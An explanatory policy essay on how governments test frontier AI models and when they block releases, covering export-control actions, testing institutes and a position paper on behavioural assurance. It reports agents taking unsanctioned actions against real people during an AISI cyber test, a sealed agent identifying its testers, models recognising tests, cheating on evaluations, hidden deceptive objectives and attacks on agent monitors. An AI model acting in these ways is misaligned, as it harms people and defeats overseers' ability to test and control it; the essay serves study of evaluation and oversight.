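The government has published no standard for when it will hold back a model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not released the June order, its reasons or its legal basis. Outsiders know about the criteria from accounts of the letters. According to Mayer Brown, the first letter cited a risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The exemption of 26 June was based on "appropriate safeguards", and the withdrawal on a new evaluation of that risk and on Anthropic's promises.

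None of this would let a developer predict whether a particular jailbreak could make it lose a product. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun to draft a scoring system for jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it needs, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because existing models could already do the same things. A shared scale would help, but the companies writing it sell the models it would be used to grade, and someone would still have to decide how much risk the public should accept.

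### Testing a model and stopping one

| Body | What it does | Must the developer take part? | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Tests models and safeguards; publishes many results | No | None |
| CAISI | Tests models and safeguards, mainly for national security risks | No | None |
| NSA director, under the June order | Decides which models count as "covered" | No | None |
| Commerce Department, under export law | Requires licences for foreign access | Yes | Can in effect take a model offline |

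In the Fable case, government testing had little to do with the shutdown. Testers examined the safeguards before the model went on sale, but it was shut down because of a later report from another company. CAISI also tested the new filter, so its work may have helped to bring the model back.

One reason to separate testing from enforcement is that a developer will show more to a tester that cannot punish it, and a company that finds a weakness should want to tell the institute. But the pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that honest findings lead to the most change where a regulator is likely to act on them. CAISI's position is awkward on both counts, because it has no enforcement power itself but belongs to the department that can shut a model down.

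Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". The European Commission already has such a statute for general-purpose models. An American version could keep CAISI as the tester, let another body decide whether to block a release, and require that body to publish its reasons.

### Are officials better testers?

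Governments know things that private evaluators do not. Intelligence agencies may know which weaknesses hostile states are looking for, and weapons scientists know which steps in building a weapon amateurs fail at. Governments can use this knowledge in classified tests, but the public cannot examine those tests and has to trust the testers. The testers could at least publish the result and how confident they are in it.

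Taxpayers pay the institutes' staff, so no developer can threaten to take its business elsewhere. But the institutes are not completely independent. In June, Anthropic promised government testers a significant allocation of computing power, staff to work beside them, and teams to work on shared priorities. This help is useful, but a tester that came to depend on it would risk losing it in a dispute with the company. The government could remove the problem by paying for its own computing, but the June order provided no new money and made its instructions subject to the funds that agencies already had.

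Political pressure is the most serious objection to government testing in the United States. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Just Security wrote that it was unclear why the government had acted against Anthropic alone, and that some suspected the government of targeting the company. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we trust Anthropic" because it had "done what we asked", according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post that relays an Axios interview. Two days later, a Pentagon official said the company was still a risk.

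Trust based on obedience is a poor measure of whether a safeguard works. Still, these remarks do not show that politics caused the June action, and Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's concern a factual basis. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was technical or political. Testing by two governments helps a little, because the US government cannot easily change what the UK's AISI publishes.

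Staffing is harder to assess. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and has taken on much work since. For comparison, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable's safeguards in one month by moving them from other teams.

Public testers can also make mistakes. In July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. AISI found that in 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber safeguards off. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI admitted its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. OpenAI correctly stressed that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use, but a tester that removes safeguards needs containment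 at least as good as the developer's. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, published an account, and later changed its security.

Finally, a developer can refuse access, delay it, or offer only a few days at the end of a project. The usual reply is that the five largest American developers with agreements would be embarrassed to pull out. That argument is less convincing for experimental models that a company never plans to release, like those that broke into Hugging Face, than for a flagship launch, because without a launch, no one is prompted to ask for a test.

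### When a model recognises the test

All these testers, public or private, mostly watch what a model does and infer how it will behave later. This goes wrong if the model can tell a test from real use. In April 2026, AISI reported on an agent it had placed in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. A model that can recognize a test environment could behave better there than in real use. OpenAI lists this kind of awareness among the limitations of its Astra results.

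A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of models have a hidden tendency to deceive their users, and that a test exposes it 90% of the time when the model does not recognise the test. A clean result then lowers the chance that a model has the tendency from 5% to about 0.5%. If a deceptive model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in them, a clean result lowers the chance only to 4.6%. If it recognises every test, the chance stays at 5%, however many tests it passes.

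Tests can miss rare failures even when the model doesn't suspect it is being tested. A model that behaves well in 300 test runs could still misbehave about 1% of the time, which would mean about 10,000 failures a day if it did a million tasks daily. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. In AISI's incident, agents misbehaved in about one run in twelve. If every run had carried the same chance, a tester who stopped after five runs would have missed the problem about two times in three.

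Models can also look more capable than they are if they cheat on tests. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

### Can tests prove that something is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), two researchers at Lexsi Labs, base an argument about law on this limit in their position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, published in May. They start from the difference between showing that a model has an ability and showing that it lacks a hidden objective. If a model completes a cyberattack in a test, the test has proved that it can. But a model that hides an objective during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so testers cannot use good behaviour to tell them apart.

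The paper calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under similar conditions, or if the evidence does not support the conclusion drawn from it. A fragile claim may still be true. The paper also compares the access that 21 laws, guidelines and other policy documents each seem to assume with the access that outside evaluators usually get, and calls the difference the "audit gap". Singapore's AI Verify does best, because testers can observe much of what it checks. California's SB 53 does badly, because verifying its claims about catastrophic risk would require looking inside the model.

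Seth and Sankarapu propose that evaluators with early access also study the model's internal workings, combining three kinds of evidence. The first comes from linear probes, simple statistical tools that use a model's internal signals to predict, for example, whether an answer is deceptive. The second comes from activation patching, which changes part of the internal computation to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The third is a comparison of the model before and after safety training. The evaluator would repeat each analysis in a secure computing environment, with minimum scores fixed beforehand, and publish the outcome even if it fell short of them.

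Behavioural tests cannot detect a model's hidden objectives if the model recognises every test and never reveals them by mistake, but most real tests don't meet those conditions. AISI's finding about Astra shows that observing a model's behaviour can still reveal actions its developer had not led people to expect. A test that catches one deceptive model in ten provides weak evidence, which is still useful if people treat it as weak.

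The title's claim about what governance "demands" is weaker. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, but it does not require anyone to prove that a model has no hidden objective. The paper also lists civil penalties among the provisions California dropped from an earlier bill, although SB 53 has penalties too. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding depends partly on judgement and that they checked only 4 of the 21 documents against the original text. These problems do not undermine a narrower version of their complaint, that officials and the public may read more into a clean test report than it can show.

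Their remedy also has problems. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, only about 9% of flagged responses would be deceptive at the 95% catch rate. Their pilot uses a model's refusal to help with bioweapons as its worked example and excludes any claim that a tester cannot settle by testing a set of examples, so it would start with behaviour that testers can already observe and leave hidden objectives for later. They also concede that parts of the method are not yet practical for the largest models, and that a developer might train a model to satisfy the probe.

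The proposal addresses the worry about immature methods by keeping the pilot voluntary, which seems right. The proposal also calls for governments to narrow the claims they ask developers to support if the pilot fails.

Another approach is to assume that a model might have hidden objectives and test whether the developer could stop it from acting on them. AISI has a team that attacks the systems companies use to monitor their own agents. The team can repeat the same attack on a monitor, and there is no reason to expect a monitor, unlike the model, to behave differently during a test. But a monitor protects people only while it is running, and AISI cannot tell remotely whether someone has switched it off.
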